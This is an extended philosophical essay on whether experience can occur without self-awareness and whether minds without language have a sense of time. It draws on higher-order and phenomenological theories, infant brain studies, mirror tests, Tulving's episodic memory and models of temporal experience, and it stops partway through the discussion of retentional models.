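# Consciousness, self-awareness and the sense of time in minds without language

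## What do consciousness, self-awareness and mental time travel mean?

Consciousness, in the most basic sense, is experience, such as feeling a pain, seeing a colour or hearing a noise. Self-awareness is a creature's awareness of itself or of its own states of mind. A sense of time, as philosophers and psychologists use the term in this context, involves some grasp that things have happened and that other things will, which is more than waking at dawn or growing hungry at noon. Adult humans have all three together so constantly that they are hard to tell apart. Philosophers have long argued over whether a creature can have one without the others. Psychologists now look for evidence in infants, in other animals, in people who grew up without a language and in people who have lost the memory of their own lives through brain damage.

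Suppose a woman has had a toothache since Monday. The tooth hurts. She also uses the information that something hurts when she chews on the left and decides to ring the dentist. Sometimes, perhaps when a colleague asks why she is frowning, she notices that she is in pain, and then she is thinking about the pain as well as the tooth. On Wednesday night she thinks, "I was in pain yesterday and I will be tomorrow." She feels pain, acts on it, notices it and thinks about it in the past and future, but an animal that does some of these things may not do them all. A dog with an abscess may also chew on its good side, but this alone doesn't show that the dog notices its own pain, let alone that it dreads being in pain the next day.

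### Four concepts of consciousness

The standard definition of experience comes from the philosopher Thomas Nagel's *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (1974). Nagel proposed that an organism has conscious mental states if and only if there is something it is like to be that organism, "something it is like for the organism". The phrase refers to how things are for the organism itself, not to what its experience resembles in our own lives. Nagel chose bats as his example because, unlike humans, they perceive the world mainly by sonar. A person who imagines hanging upside down in an attic and catching insects by mouth learns at most what it would be like for a person to behave as a bat does, though there may still be a quite definite way things are for the bat.

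Philosophers call experience in this sense phenomenal consciousness. The toothache has it simply because it hurts. The definition does not refer to language, thought or usefulness. Nagel held that no description of what a mental state does could capture phenomenal consciousness, since the same description might fit a robot that behaved like a person and felt nothing. He allowed that such a robot might be impossible, but thought we could not discover this merely by analysing the concept of experience.

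Phenomenal consciousness is only one of the things people mean by "consciousness". In *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*, the philosopher Ned Block (1995) called consciousness a "mongrel concept", meaning that the word stands for several different things and that writers reason badly when they confuse them. He compared this to Aristotle's use of "velocity" sometimes for average speed and sometimes for instantaneous speed, without seeing the difference. Block distinguished four concepts of consciousness.

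Block admitted that he could not define phenomenal consciousness without circularity. One can only offer near-synonyms and examples, such as seeing, hearing, smelling and having a pain.

A state is access-conscious if its content is available as a premise in reasoning and for the rational control of action and speech. Block did not require availability for speech, so that animals without language, such as chimpanzees, could have access-conscious states. The woman's pain is access-conscious because she can use the information that something is wrong in her jaw to reason and act.

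To show that experience and access are different, Block described someone deep in conversation who realises at noon that a pneumatic drill has been digging up the street outside for some time. On Block's reading, the person heard the noise all along, but the information became available for reasoning and action only at noon. Block conceded that the case rests on introspection, and one can resist it, because someone who had been raising her voice over the drill was arguably already making some use of the information. For the opposite combination, access without experience, Block had to invent a case based on blindsight. People with blindsight have damage to the primary visual cortex and say they see nothing in part of their visual field, yet guess correctly, when pressed, whether a line there is vertical or horizontal. Block imagined a patient who learned to prompt such guesses unaided, so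 that the knowledge of a line came to mind with no visual experience of it. No such patient seems to exist, but the example needs only to be conceivable, because it is meant to separate two concepts.

Monitoring-consciousness is awareness of one's own mental states. It might be an inner perception, an information-processing system's scanning of itself, or a thought that one is in a certain state. In the drill example, a person has this awareness if she realises at noon that she has been *hearing* a noise, but not if she realises only that there has been a noise in the street. Noticing that one has a toothache is also monitoring-consciousness.

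Self-consciousness, the last of the four, is having a concept of the self and being able to use it in thinking about oneself. A pain can be phenomenally conscious or access-conscious, and a person is conscious in either sense by having such a state. Self-consciousness, unlike these two, applies only to people and other creatures that think about themselves, and Block doubted that "a self-conscious state" would make sense.

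Block later told the interviewer Neil Manson that the four, with "reflective" replacing "monitoring", are scientifically disparate things. Some philosophers and psychologists disagree and think that phenomenal consciousness will turn out to be a kind of access or monitoring, though even they need the separate terms to state their view.

### Kinds of self-awareness

None of the four concepts includes time. The woman who thinks "I was in pain yesterday" is using a concept of herself and also placing herself in the past, so self-awareness needs to be divided into kinds as well.

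The least demanding kind of self-awareness is bodily: awareness of one's own body, of where its parts are and what they are doing. A cat judges whether it will fit through a gap in a fence, and when it licks a sore paw it does not mistake another cat's paw for its own. A creature may have this awareness without any concept of a self. *Self-Consciousness*, an entry in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, says more generally that there is a strong case for a form of self-consciousness that does not involve thinking *that* something is true of oneself. The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez is the main source for this idea.

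Reflective self-awareness is thinking of oneself, or of one's own mental states, as one's own. It includes Block's self-consciousness, and also monitoring when that takes the form of a thought. One can think about oneself without reflective self-awareness. A man might see a stooped figure on a shop's security screen and think that the fellow ought to stand up straight, without realising that he is looking at himself. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry also makes a distinction, which goes back to Kant, between being conscious of oneself as an object, one of the things one can think about, and being conscious of oneself as the subject doing the thinking.

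Experimenters have mostly looked for self-awareness with a mirror. In the mark test, they put a spot of colour on an animal's forehead and watch whether it tries to wipe the spot off when it sees its reflection. Chimpanzees often do, though human children typically do not before about a year and a half. It is unclear which kind of self-awareness passing the test demonstrates. Block wondered whether the test measures only an understanding of mirrors, but then asked what that understanding could be other than seeing that the animal in the mirror is oneself. Perhaps an animal can pass just by matching the body in the mirror with the body it feels. In any case, it need only recognise itself as it is at present.

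The most demanding idea is that of a self that lasts over time. Someone who has it thinks of herself as the same person who sat in the dentist's chair last year and who will sit in it again on Friday. A creature could in principle recognise its body in a mirror, and even notice its own pain, without ever connecting its present self to an earlier or later one.

### Memory and mental time travel

The vocabulary for this last kind of self-awareness comes mostly from research on memory, especially that of the Toronto psychologist Endel Tulving. In 1972 Tulving distinguished semantic memory, which is memory for facts, from episodic memory, which is memory for particular events that one has lived through. For example, knowing that one had a wisdom tooth out at nineteen is semantic memory, while remembering the taste of the gauze and the drive home is episodic memory. A third kind, procedural memory,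 is memory for skills, such as brushing one's teeth.

Tulving (1985), in *Memory and Consciousness*, paired each kind of memory with a kind of consciousness. Renoult and Rugg, in *An historical perspective on Endel Tulving's episodic-semantic distinction*, set out what the pairing involved:

- **Procedural memory** goes with *anoetic* ("not-knowing") consciousness. A creature that has only this may be aware of its surroundings and of its own internal states, but it cannot get beyond the present.
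- **Semantic memory** goes with *noetic* ("knowing") consciousness. The creature can think of objects and events that are not in front of it, though it does so from the standpoint of the present.
- **Episodic memory** goes with *autonoetic* ("self-knowing") consciousness, which Tulving described as mediating a person's "awareness of his or her existence and identity in subjective time".

Autonoetic consciousness is awareness of a remembered or imagined event as part of one's own past or future. According to Tulving, it gives remembering the sense of being back there, which is missing when one merely knows that something happened.

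Tulving at first described semantic memory as the memory needed to use language, which would have ruled out infants and animals. By 1983, as Renoult and Rugg recount, he preferred "knowledge of the world" and pointed out that much of what we know is hard to put into words.

The 1972 definition of episodic memory described a system that stores information about dated events and their relations in space and time. An animal might meet that definition by its behaviour alone. By the time of Tulving's *Origin of Autonoesis in Episodic Memory*, the definition also included re-experiencing the event through autonoetic awareness. Researchers can try to study this experience in human adults by asking about it. In a procedure Tulving introduced, people say of each word on a test whether they *remember* meeting it earlier or just *know* that they did. Birds and six-month-old babies cannot answer that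 question. Researchers who study animals therefore often speak of episodic-like memory, meaning memory for what happened, where and when, as shown by behaviour. The term implies nothing about what remembering is like for the animal, or whether it is like anything.

The link between episodic memory and autonoetic consciousness has critics. In *Episodic memory without autonoetic consciousness*, the philosopher Felipe De Brigard argues that Tulving never settled what the latter term meant. Tulving first used it to distinguish remembering from imagining, but within a few lines also made it necessary for imagining one's own future. People also report much the same kind of experience when they imagine how a past event might have gone differently, which is neither remembering nor looking ahead. De Brigard would define episodic memory by the information it handles and what it does with that information,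 and investigate the accompanying experience case by case. By this definition, an animal could have full episodic memory even if it had no experience of reliving the past.

Mental time travel is reliving past events and imagining future ones. *Mental time travel and the evolution of the human mind* (Suddendorf and Corballis, 1997) gives the best-known definition: the mental reconstruction of personal events from the past and the mental construction of possible events in the future. The psychologists Thomas Suddendorf and Michael Corballis coined the term, though Renoult and Rugg credit it to Tulving. It already appears in the subtitle of Suddendorf's thesis, *Discovery of the Fourth Dimension* (1994). The woman with the toothache travels mentally in time when she goes back over last night's throbbing or pictures herself in the dentist's chair on Friday. Merely knowing that dentists close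 on Sundays is also a thought about time, but it isn't mental time travel.

### The two questions

These terms let us ask whether experience can occur without self-awareness, and whether a mind without language can have any sense of past or future.

The first question is whether a toothache could hurt a creature that never thought of itself as hurting. Nagel assumed that it could, and remarked in a footnote that animals with no beliefs at all about their experiences still have them. Block put the burden of proof on anyone who doubts that dogs and babies have experiences merely because they may not build a complex model of themselves. Others deny that consciousness and self-awareness can be separated so cleanly. According to higher-order theories, a state becomes conscious only when the creature in some way represents itself as being in it, while according to pre-reflective theories, every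 experience already includes a faint awareness of itself, before any reflection.

The word "any" matters in the second question. Mental time travel is the richest sense of past and future that anyone has described, and a creature might lack it but still represent, more simply, that one thing came before another. It might also do less than that, and only update its representation of the present.

An answer to the first question does not settle the second. Suppose that experience can occur without self-awareness, and that the dog's abscess hurts although the dog has no thought of itself. The dog may live wholly in the present or keep some record of when things happened, and the abscess hurts in either case. If instead every experience involves some awareness of oneself, that awareness might still reach no further than the present moment.

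The last possibility has a real example in K.C., a Canadian whom Tulving studied for many years. K.C. suffered brain damage in a motorcycle accident in 1981. Tulving judged his self-awareness to be normal, and he spoke normally and understood clocks and calendars. But he was incapable of mental time travel. He could not remember any event from his life or imagine what he might do later the same day.

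The questions are connected in one way, if Suddendorf and Corballis are right. They list self-awareness among the capacities that mental time travel requires, so a creature with no awareness of itself could not relive its past or picture its future. Self-awareness does not require mental time travel, however, since K.C. was self-aware but could not travel mentally in time. A creature without self-awareness might also still represent the past or the future in some less personal way.

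## Can a creature have experience without being aware of itself?

A woman with a toothache may be busy for most of the day and give the pain no thought, but she would still say that her tooth hurt all that time. Higher-order theorists think that she must still be aware of the pain in some way. So do phenomenologists, who hold the pre-reflective view of Edmund Husserl and Jean-Paul Sartre. First-order theorists think that she only needs to feel the tooth, and can do so without being aware of feeling it. Only the first-order view allows experience with no self-awareness at all. But higher-order theorists and phenomenologists mean such different things by self-awareness that they disagree about which creatures have it.

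### The higher-order argument

The argument starts from unconscious mental states. Almost everyone now accepts that people have beliefs and desires they are unaware of, and higher-order theorists think the same is true of perception. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness* gives the example of a driver who "comes to" after some miles of daydreaming. He must have seen the road, or he would have crashed. People with blindsight can reach for objects in the blind part of their visual field with at least about 80 per cent of normal accuracy. D.F., a patient with brain damage, cannot tell by looking which way a slot is turned, yet she holds a letter at the right angle when she posts it through the slot.

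The next premise is that a state is conscious only if its subject is in some way aware of being in it. The last premise is that to be aware of something is to represent it, by perceiving it or thinking about it. It follows that a pain is conscious only if the creature represents itself as having it. This representation is called "higher-order" because it is about another state of mind. Most versions add that the awareness must not come from conscious inference, because a man whose analyst convinces him that he wants to kill his boss may know about the desire without feeling it.

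David Rosenthal, the theory's main proponent, thinks that the representation is a thought, roughly "I am in pain", which the pain causes. The thought is usually unconscious, so the woman does not notice it. Peter Carruthers proposed in a 1996 book that the pain need only be *available* to such thoughts, even if none occurs. His version avoids a difficulty for Rosenthal's, which is that someone looking down on a city sees trees, cars, roofs and hundreds of colours at once, and it is hard to believe that she has a separate thought about seeing each of them.

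One could resist the argument by denying that perception is ever unconscious. Fred Dretske suggested that the supposed cases involve something coarser, more like belief than perception. This seems strained for D.F., whose grip fits the size of a block that she cannot describe. Robert Kirk accepted unconscious perception but proposed that conscious perceptions are available to belief and thought, while unconscious ones only guide movement. I think Kirk's proposal reveals a weakness in the argument. A person with blindsight is unaware of *seeing* the line in front of him, but in his thinking he is also unaware of *the line*, and we can't tell from the examples which of these makes his seeing unconscious.

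Dretske also offered a counterexample to the second premise. Suppose someone looks carefully at two patterns of spots that are identical except that one has an extra spot. She sees all the spots but does not notice that the patterns differ. Dretske concluded that she has a conscious experience of the extra spot without being aware that she has it. Rosenthal and others reply that she may well be aware of seeing a spot there, and unaware only that this spot is the difference. The reply shows that higher-order theory can accommodate the case, but it gives no reason to believe that she has a thought about seeing each spot.

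It is also unclear how such a thought, itself unconscious, could make a pain hurt if the pain would feel like nothing without it. Rosenthal points to people who take a wine-tasting course and find that wine tastes different as they learn new concepts. But "oaky" is a concept of a quality in the wine, not of the experience of drinking it. Rosenthal also cites dental patients who report pain under the drill although the nerve is dead. He thinks that fear and vibration lead them to think they are in pain, and that this thought is enough to give them a conscious experience of pain. A simpler explanation is that expecting pain produced some, just as expecting relief can reduce it. Block objects that merely thinking one is in pain should not be awful in the way that pain is.

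### Infants and other animals

Under Rosenthal's theory, a dog's abscess hurts only if the dog can think that it is in pain. That thought seems to require a concept of pain, or at least of experience, and psychologists disagree about whether even chimpanzees have such concepts. Carruthers's *Sympathy and subjectivity* (1999) observes that hardly anyone credits cats, dogs, sheep or pigs with higher-order thoughts, and argues that this makes a powerful case against their having conscious states. The same reasoning would also count against babies having conscious states.

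Until the 1980s, many clinicians also thought that newborns could not consciously feel pain, but their reason was that a newborn's nervous system was too immature. Surgeons operated on newborns without anaesthetic (Passos-Ferreira, 2026, *Infant Consciousness*). Behavioural and brain evidence has since persuaded many experts that newborns do feel pain.

Most people therefore reverse the higher-order argument. They reason that babies and dogs feel pain but cannot think about their pain, so pain does not require such thoughts. Carruthers has suggested that imagination misleads us into our confidence about animals, because we picture the dog's pain with conscious images of our own and then attribute what we have pictured to the dog. That might explain why we believe the dog feels pain, but it doesn't show that the belief is false.

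Most higher-order theorists want to count babies and dogs as conscious, so they argue that the required thought is simpler than it looks. Rosenthal has long held that the "I" in "I am in pain" need only distinguish the creature from everything else. A cat that licks its own paw may have that much of a self-concept. It is harder to show that animals have the concept of a mental state. Rocco Gennaro once suggested that an animal might think "this is different from that" about two of its experiences, but it is unclear what would make "this" refer to an experience of red instead of to something red. Gennaro later credited animals with a simple concept of seeing, but an animal can keep track of where another's eyes are pointing without thinking about a mental state. Robert Van Gulick proposed that the awareness might be implicit in how a state guides behaviour. But drinking is in this sense an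 implicit sign of thirst, so by that standard every mental state of every creature might be conscious.

Rosenthal, in *Dennett, Nonhuman Animals, and Consciousness*, has since argued that infants and many animals do have higher-order thoughts. An infant has to learn that the sight of its mother goes with the sound of her voice. Neither sight nor hearing can represent that connection, so the infant must have simple thoughts that one kind of sensation goes with another. These thoughts are higher-order because they are about sensations. To the objection that the infant might just connect the face with the voice, Rosenthal answers that the infant has access to them only through its sensations. I do not find this convincing, because adults have access to the weather only through their senses, yet they can think that thunder follows lightning without thinking about seeing or hearing.

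Rosenthal does not extend the argument to thoughts. He thinks children become aware of their thoughts by learning to say what they think, so infants and animals may have conscious sensations but no conscious thoughts.

He also describes an experiment that might distinguish conscious from unconscious sight in an animal. In 1995, Alan Cowey and Petra Stoerig tested three macaques that had lost normal vision on the right after surgery removed their left primary visual cortex. The monkeys had learned to touch the place on a screen where a stimulus appeared, or a separate spot if there was none. When a stimulus appeared on their blind side, they chose "nothing there" if that option was available. If it wasn't, they often touched the correct place. They never chose "nothing there" for stimuli on their good side, and Rosenthal infers that they saw those consciously. A first-order theorist can say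 the same, because the monkeys were classifying what was on the screen rather than their own experience of seeing it.

Carruthers eventually gave up higher-order theory for a first-order view. In *The Positive Semantic Argument*, he claims that there is no fact of the matter about whether animals have experiences, though a first-order view might be expected to imply that they do. He argues that asking whether a monkey has experiences means asking whether its mind contains states like *this*, where each of us picks out "this" by attending to an experience of our own. If "this" referred to a special inner property, the monkey would either have the property or lack it, but Carruthers thinks that no such property exists. So "like this" can only mean that our own dispositions to judge would class the monkey's state with ours if the monkey had those dispositions. But such a monkey could reflect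 on its experiences, so it would no longer have the kind of mind we were asking about.

Carruthers does not think we can fall back on degrees of similarity between animal minds and ours. In *The Negative Semantic Argument*, he points out that different animal minds resemble ours in different respects, and that it makes no sense to call a state phenomenally conscious to some degree.

He applies the conclusion to infants too. Oddly, this means that the question of whether a child's toothache is conscious would have no answer until she learned to reflect, and then the answer would be definitely yes, though her tooth and her crying might be the same as before. Barcellos (2025), in *Why We Must Care About Animal Consciousness*, traces Carruthers's conclusion to two assumptions, one about how the brain makes information widely available and the other about our concepts of experience. One can reject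 either. Anyone who agrees with Nagel that there is a definite way things are for a bat will think the question about the monkey has an answer.

### The pre-reflective view

In 1943 Sartre described a man counting his cigarettes. The man attends to the cigarettes and not to himself, but if someone asks what he is doing, he replies at once, "I am counting." Sartre concluded that the man had been aware of counting all along, without attending to it. Philosophers call this pre-reflective self-awareness, and Dan Zahavi is among its leading defenders today. Giustina, in *Varieties of Self-Apprehension*, notes that its proponents agree at least that it involves neither attending to the experience nor describing it. For example, a man drinking whisky can be aware of tasting it while he attends to the whisky, and without classifying the taste as peaty.

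Unlike Rosenthal's theory, the phenomenological view involves no second mental state. The awareness belongs to the experience itself and requires no concepts, so every creature that has experiences has it. These creatures include various animals that cannot ascribe experiences to themselves, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenological Approaches to Self-Consciousness*. A phenomenologist can therefore say that the dog with the abscess is in pain and self-aware, though it never thinks about itself.

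The main argument for the view is a regress:

1. Suppose that a mental state is conscious only because a second state represents it.
2. If the second state must also be conscious, a third must represent it, and so on without end.
3. Nobody has infinitely many mental states at once.
4. So some state must be conscious without a further state representing it.

Rosenthal avoids the regress by denying that the second state must be conscious. Phenomenologists reply that he then has to explain how one unconscious state can make another conscious. That is a fair demand, but it is the old puzzle about how a thought could make a pain hurt, and it doesn't depend on the regress. The regress argument also rules out, at best, only one source of consciousness. First-order theorists, like phenomenologists, deny that a second state is needed, so they face no regress even though they don't believe that experience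 is aware of itself.

Harry Frankfurt argued more directly that being conscious of something without being aware of this consciousness would be an unconscious experience, which is not what we ordinarily mean by consciousness. A first-order theorist will say that Frankfurt has confused having an experience with being aware of having it. Consulting our own experience does not help, because people disagree about what they find. Uriah Kriegel finds a constant, peripheral awareness of his own experience, but Gennaro doubts that it is there when one is busy putting together a bookcase.

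Even if Kriegel is right, the awareness he describes might not be awareness of a *self*. Zahavi says that all experience has "for-me-ness". Another person may know that the woman has a toothache, and even have a similar one, but her pain is present to her in a way that it is to nobody else. According to *What Is Pre-Reflective Self-Consciousness an Awareness Of?*, this could mean that she is aware only of the experience ("there is a pain") or that she is also aware of herself as its subject ("I am in pain"). The paper defends the second view but concedes that introspection by adults cannot establish it for infants and animals, who might lack this awareness of themselves.

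Critics such as Barry Dainton and José Luis Bermúdez deny that even adults have a sense of owning their experiences in addition to the experiences themselves. Phenomenologists answer that by "for-me-ness" they never meant anything additional, so it is hard to see what the two sides disagree about. If for-me-ness is just the way an experience is present to whoever has it, a newborn in pain has it too, but we learn nothing more about the newborn by calling it self-awareness. If it is awareness of oneself as the subject of the experience, we need evidence that newborns have it.

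### The first-order view

Dretske and Michael Tye explain experience in terms of how it represents the world and the body. On their view, to experience red is to represent it in finer detail than our concepts can capture, in a way that can guide how we think about red things and act towards them. A toothache represents trouble in the tooth. Dretske held that a state is conscious if it makes us conscious of something, whether or not we are aware of the state itself. If this is right, the woman's pain could be conscious all Tuesday without her being aware of it.

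Defenders of the first-order view often point out that when we try to attend to our experience of a red rose, we seem to find only the redness of the rose. This fits their view but does not refute Rosenthal's, because the higher-order thoughts he proposes are mostly unconscious, so we would not notice them.

Block, who separates experience from monitoring and self-consciousness, reaches the same conclusion without accepting that experience is only a matter of representing things.

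D.F. is also a problem for first-order theorists, because her unconscious sight of the slot is detailed enough to guide her hand. They can follow Kirk and say that this sight is unconscious because it guides her hand but not her thoughts. But then a creature must have thoughts of some kind to have experiences, and it is not obvious how much a newborn or a fish thinks. This requirement is still much easier to meet than Rosenthal's, since the thoughts may be about milk or food.

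### Signs of experience in infants

Testing these views on infants requires a sign of experience that does not depend on speech. Kouider and colleagues looked for one in the brain in *A neural marker of perceptual consciousness in infants* (2013). When adults are shown a picture very briefly, a late wave of electrical activity appears about 300 milliseconds afterwards, but only if the picture lasts long enough for them to report seeing it. Kouider's team flashed faces to 80 infants aged five, 12 and 15 months, with other images before and after to mask them. All three age groups had a late wave that increased abruptly at around the expected threshold. In the five-month-olds it was weak and began after about 900 milliseconds, compared with 750 in the older infants.

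Science News reported the result under a suitably cautious headline, *Disputed signs of consciousness seen in babies' brains*. In a reply to readers of his essay, Carruthers mentions several findings that the late wave in adults reflects preparing a response and not consciousness. The infants had no response to prepare, so either that explanation does not apply to them or their wave differs from the adult one.

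Later studies have found similar signs at younger ages. Passos-Ferreira describes experiments in which infants hear a repeated pattern of tones, such as several identical ones followed by a different one. After a while the infant should expect the different tone at the end, so a run of identical tones breaks the pattern. Newborns and three-month-olds show a late brain response to such violations that resembles the response in conscious adults. In another experiment, infants see a rapid stream of images containing two targets. Adults miss the second target if it comes too soon after the first, and by three to five months infants' brains show a slower version of the same effect.

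Some evidence points against early consciousness. In 2021, Yusuke Nakashima and colleagues found that young infants could perceive objects under masking that makes them invisible to older infants and adults. Masking is thought to work by disrupting feedback in the brain's visual areas. If it has no effect before six or seven months, that feedback may not yet exist. Under a theory that identifies conscious vision with such feedback, younger infants would not consciously see anything.

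Researchers also sometimes define consciousness to include more than their tests can detect. *Are Babies Conscious?* (Downes, 2026) discusses an October 2026 *New York Times* article about a baby whose brain responded to a distinctive set of tones. The article quotes Topun Austin, a neonatologist, who says consciousness creates "the feeling of who we are and where we are". The brain response may be a sign that the baby consciously heard the tones, but it hardly shows that the baby had a feeling of who it was.

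Higher-order theorists can accept all these measurements. Those who think higher-order awareness depends on a mature prefrontal cortex can say that young infants process faces and tones without experiencing them. Rosenthal can say that the infants do experience them and have simple thoughts about their own sensations. But a higher-order theorist cannot both take the late wave as proof of experience at five months and deny that five-month-olds represent their own mental states.

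### What mirrors can show

According to studies reviewed in *Three Levels of Consciousness* (Wechsler, 2019), children typically begin to recognise themselves in mirrors between 18 and 21 months, and most can do so by 24 months. This is more than a year after the late wave appears. Whether this gap means that infants spend a year having experiences without being aware of themselves depends on what the mirror test measures.

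The psychologist Gordon Gallup introduced the mirror test in 1970. He gave chimpanzees about ten days to get used to a mirror, anaesthetised them, and put odourless red dye above one eye and on the opposite ear. After waking, they rarely touched the marks until he brought the mirror back, when they began touching them often. Chimpanzees with no experience of mirrors did not, and neither did monkeys.

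Later results for other animals have been mixed. Wechsler finds that great apes pass the mirror test but finds no compelling evidence that monkeys do. In one study, one of three elephants touched the mark, while two elephants in an earlier study showed no self-recognition. Three of five magpies showed some behaviour directed at their own bodies, but jackdaws in a similar experiment showed no sign of recognising themselves.

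The cleaner wrasse, a fish that eats parasites off other fish, has also passed the mirror test. In 2019, Masanori Kohda and colleagues reported putting a brown mark on each fish's throat, where it could see the mark only in a mirror. Three of the four fish scraped their throats on the bottom of the tank after looking at their reflections. They did not do this without a mirror or when the mark was transparent.

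Passing the mirror test shows that an animal can use a reflection to find something on its own body. In *Self Concept and Other Daemons*, Epstein (1986) argued that everything people cite as evidence of a self-concept is just behaviour partly controlled by one's own body or actions. Epstein and two colleagues had earlier trained pigeons to peck at spots on themselves that they could see only in a mirror. Gallup's chimpanzees had no such training, so they may have passed in some other way. Still, the pigeons make it hard to infer a rich self-concept from passing alone.

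Failing the mirror test is even weaker evidence about self-awareness than passing it. An animal that does not care about a dab of red dye has no reason to touch it, whereas the brown mark on the wrasse looked like a parasite, which a cleaner fish has reason to care about. Children who fail at 12 months still have some awareness of themselves, since even newborns distinguish their own crying from that of other babies. Mark Nielsen and Cheryl Dissanayake found that self-recognition emerges at about the same age as pretend play and a kind of imitation in which the child copies an adult's action as it happens. A child who pretends that a banana is a telephone has to keep two ideas of the banana in mind, and a child at a mirror may likewise have to connect the reflection with an idea of how she looks. Children may start to pass at 18 months because they have developed this general ability, rather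 than because they have just become self-aware. Even then, they recognize themselves only in the present, as experiments with delayed video show.

This evidence doesn't count against Rosenthal's theory, because the higher-order thought it requires is about a state of mind, whereas the mark test concerns the body. A baby might fail the test but still have a simple thought about her pain, and a fish might pass it without having any thoughts about its mind. The gap between showing the late wave and passing the mark test is evidence only against the view that experience requires recognising oneself from the outside.

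### Experience without a sense of self

After long meditation or a strong dose of a psychedelic drug, some adults report that they themselves seemed to disappear. They may say there was light or sound but nobody to whom it was happening. If they are right, an experience can lack any awareness of its subject. It could still have for-me-ness in the thin sense, since the light was present to them and to nobody else.

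Such reports are hard to interpret because of when they are made. Someone who notices during the experience that her self has vanished is already reflecting on what is happening to her. If she notices only afterwards, she has to rely on memory. She may have had a faint sense of herself that she does not remember. Or her memory may present the experience as part of her own past, as Tulving thought episodic memory does, although it did not seem to be hers at the time. So neither her remembering the experience nor her saying that her self was gone shows whether she was aware of herself during it.

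The same problem affects Sartre's example. The man says "I am counting" only after someone has asked him. He may have been aware of counting all along, or the question may have made him aware of it. Husserl thought that reflection always comes slightly after the experience, and he and Sartre both accepted that it changes the experience to some extent. If so, reflection is a poor way to find out what experience is like without it.

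Some people with schizophrenia say that a thought now in their mind is not theirs. They may be aware of having the thought and deny only that they produced it, since their complaint is that it is in their own mind. Such reports therefore may not be a counterexample to the view that every conscious state comes with the thought "I am in this state", although they look like one.

Rosenthal could also accept that people in deep meditation had no sense of themselves. The higher-order thought "I am seeing light" would normally be unconscious, so they would not have noticed it. But people would not notice such a thought during ordinary experience either, so descriptions of ordinary experience cannot support his theory.

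## Does experience itself include a just-past and an about-to-come?

"Three Blind Mice" opens with three descending notes. A listener would hear separate sounds rather than a tune if each note vanished from her mind before the next began, and a discord if she heard all three at once. To hear the tune, she seems to need the earlier notes to remain in her experience in some way, but as past. A throbbing toothache is similar, because each throb feels like a rise from the lull before it. Feeling a throb doesn't seem to require words or any thought about oneself, so even a baby's experience may include a little of the past.

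The psychologist William James wrote in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890) that "a succession of feelings, in and of itself, is not a feeling of succession." If the experience of one note simply gives way to the experience of the next, neither experience includes the fact that one note came after the other, so something more must explain how the listener hears them as a succession.

James also imagined a creature that lacked this something more. Its consciousness would light up only the present instant, as a glow-worm lights only the spot where it sits. He thought the creature could conceivably still speak sensibly and choose well, as long as something produced its states in a sensible order. If he was right, well-timed behaviour does not by itself show that an animal experiences time passing.

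### The specious present

James thought that human consciousness always spans more than an instant. He borrowed E. R. Clay's term *specious present* for the short stretch of time that we seem to experience all at once as now. Someone who watches a shooting star seems to see its whole path in the present, although most of the flight is over by the time it goes out. James did not think that this required ordinary memory. He wrote that a creature might be unable to recall anything that had dropped out of the specious present and still have a sense of time that covered the last few seconds.

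Estimates of how long the specious present lasts range from about 0.3 to 12 seconds, largely because they rest on different kinds of evidence. James's figure of a dozen seconds came from an experiment in which people could grasp up to 40 rapid strokes of sound as a group. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Specious Present* points out, the experiment tested how accurately people recalled the strokes afterwards. Ernst Pöppel's figure of two to three seconds rests partly on the finding that people can accurately reproduce the length of a sound or a light only up to about that limit. Neither result measures what people hear or see at once. Someone who claps three times, a second apart, still remembers the first clap at the third but no longer hears it. *Physical time within human time* draws on Pöppel's work and suggests about three seconds, but a 2023 commentary on the paper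 puts the experienced present at one second, and probably less.

White (2020), in *The perceived present*, gives a still shorter figure of about 100 milliseconds, but this is how long the brain labels perceptual information as "present". White leaves open whether this information is conscious. In White's account, information about order is labelled separately, so the brain can register that one sound came before another even when both are past.

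### Retention and protention

Edmund Husserl described experience within such a present as having three parts at every moment: a *primal impression* of what is happening now, a *retention* of what has just happened and a *protention* towards what is about to happen. When the listener hears the second note of "Three Blind Mice", she retains the first as just past and already anticipates the third. The retention is not a faint repeat of the first note, or she would hear two notes together. Nor is it a recollection, which would bring back something that had left her mind, because the first note has not yet left. A protention can be as definite as the expected third note or as vague as a sense that something will come next. If the pianist stops after two notes, the listener notices at once, though she had not been thinking about the future.

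Phenomenologists also use retention to explain pre-reflective self-awareness. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of the argument, a listener retains her *hearing* of a note as well as the note, so in hearing a melody she is already aware of her own ongoing experience. Michael Tye, a first-order theorist, disagrees. He says that when he sees a red flash and then a green one, he experiences the green flash as following the red one, but he doesn't experience one experience as following the other. If Tye is right, a creature could hear a tune while being aware only of the sounds.

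### Three models of temporal experience

Philosophers have three main accounts of how we are, or seem to be, aware of change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Consciousness* (2010) calls them cinematic, retentional and extensional.

On the cinematic model, experience is a rapid series of still snapshots. Thomas Reid held in the eighteenth century that, strictly speaking, nobody sees a body move; we see where it is and remember where it was. Critics of this model repeat James's point about succession. Barry Dainton imagines five people facing a tennis match with their eyes shut. Each in turn opens her eyes for an instant. Together they get five glimpses of the game in the right order, but none of them sees the ball move. Philippe Chuard, who defends the model today, points out that one person's snapshots come with memories of the earlier ones, and that she can't detect the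 small jumps between them. He thinks this is why she seems to see motion when she doesn't. But remembering where the ball was is much less vivid than seeing it move.

L.M., a patient with brain damage, could no longer see movement. Tea looked frozen as she poured it, "like a glacier", and she could not tell when to stop. People were suddenly in one place or another without her having seen them move. She could still see that things had changed position, so seeing movement must involve more than seeing that something has changed position.

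A defender of snapshots can reply that the brain adds an impression of motion to each snapshot. Robin Le Poidevin cites the waterfall illusion, in which, after someone stares at a waterfall, part of the bank beside it seems to flow upwards without getting any higher. If the brain can create an impression of motion without one of changing position, perhaps a single snapshot can contain that impression. Critics answer that even this illusory motion seems to go on for some time, and that there is no reason to think the brain has a similar mechanism for melodies.

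On the retentional model, which includes Husserl's theory, each experience is momentary, or nearly so, but represents a stretch of time. The model has to explain why notes represented at the same moment sound like a sequence instead of a chord. Many retentional theorists answer that a representation need not have the properties it represents, just as a one-line diary entry can cover a week. This lets a momentary experience represent a stretch of time without contradiction, but it does not explain why representing a note as just past should be like hearing it instead of merely believing that it sounded. Dainton complains that Husserl stipulates that retentions have the features his theory needs.

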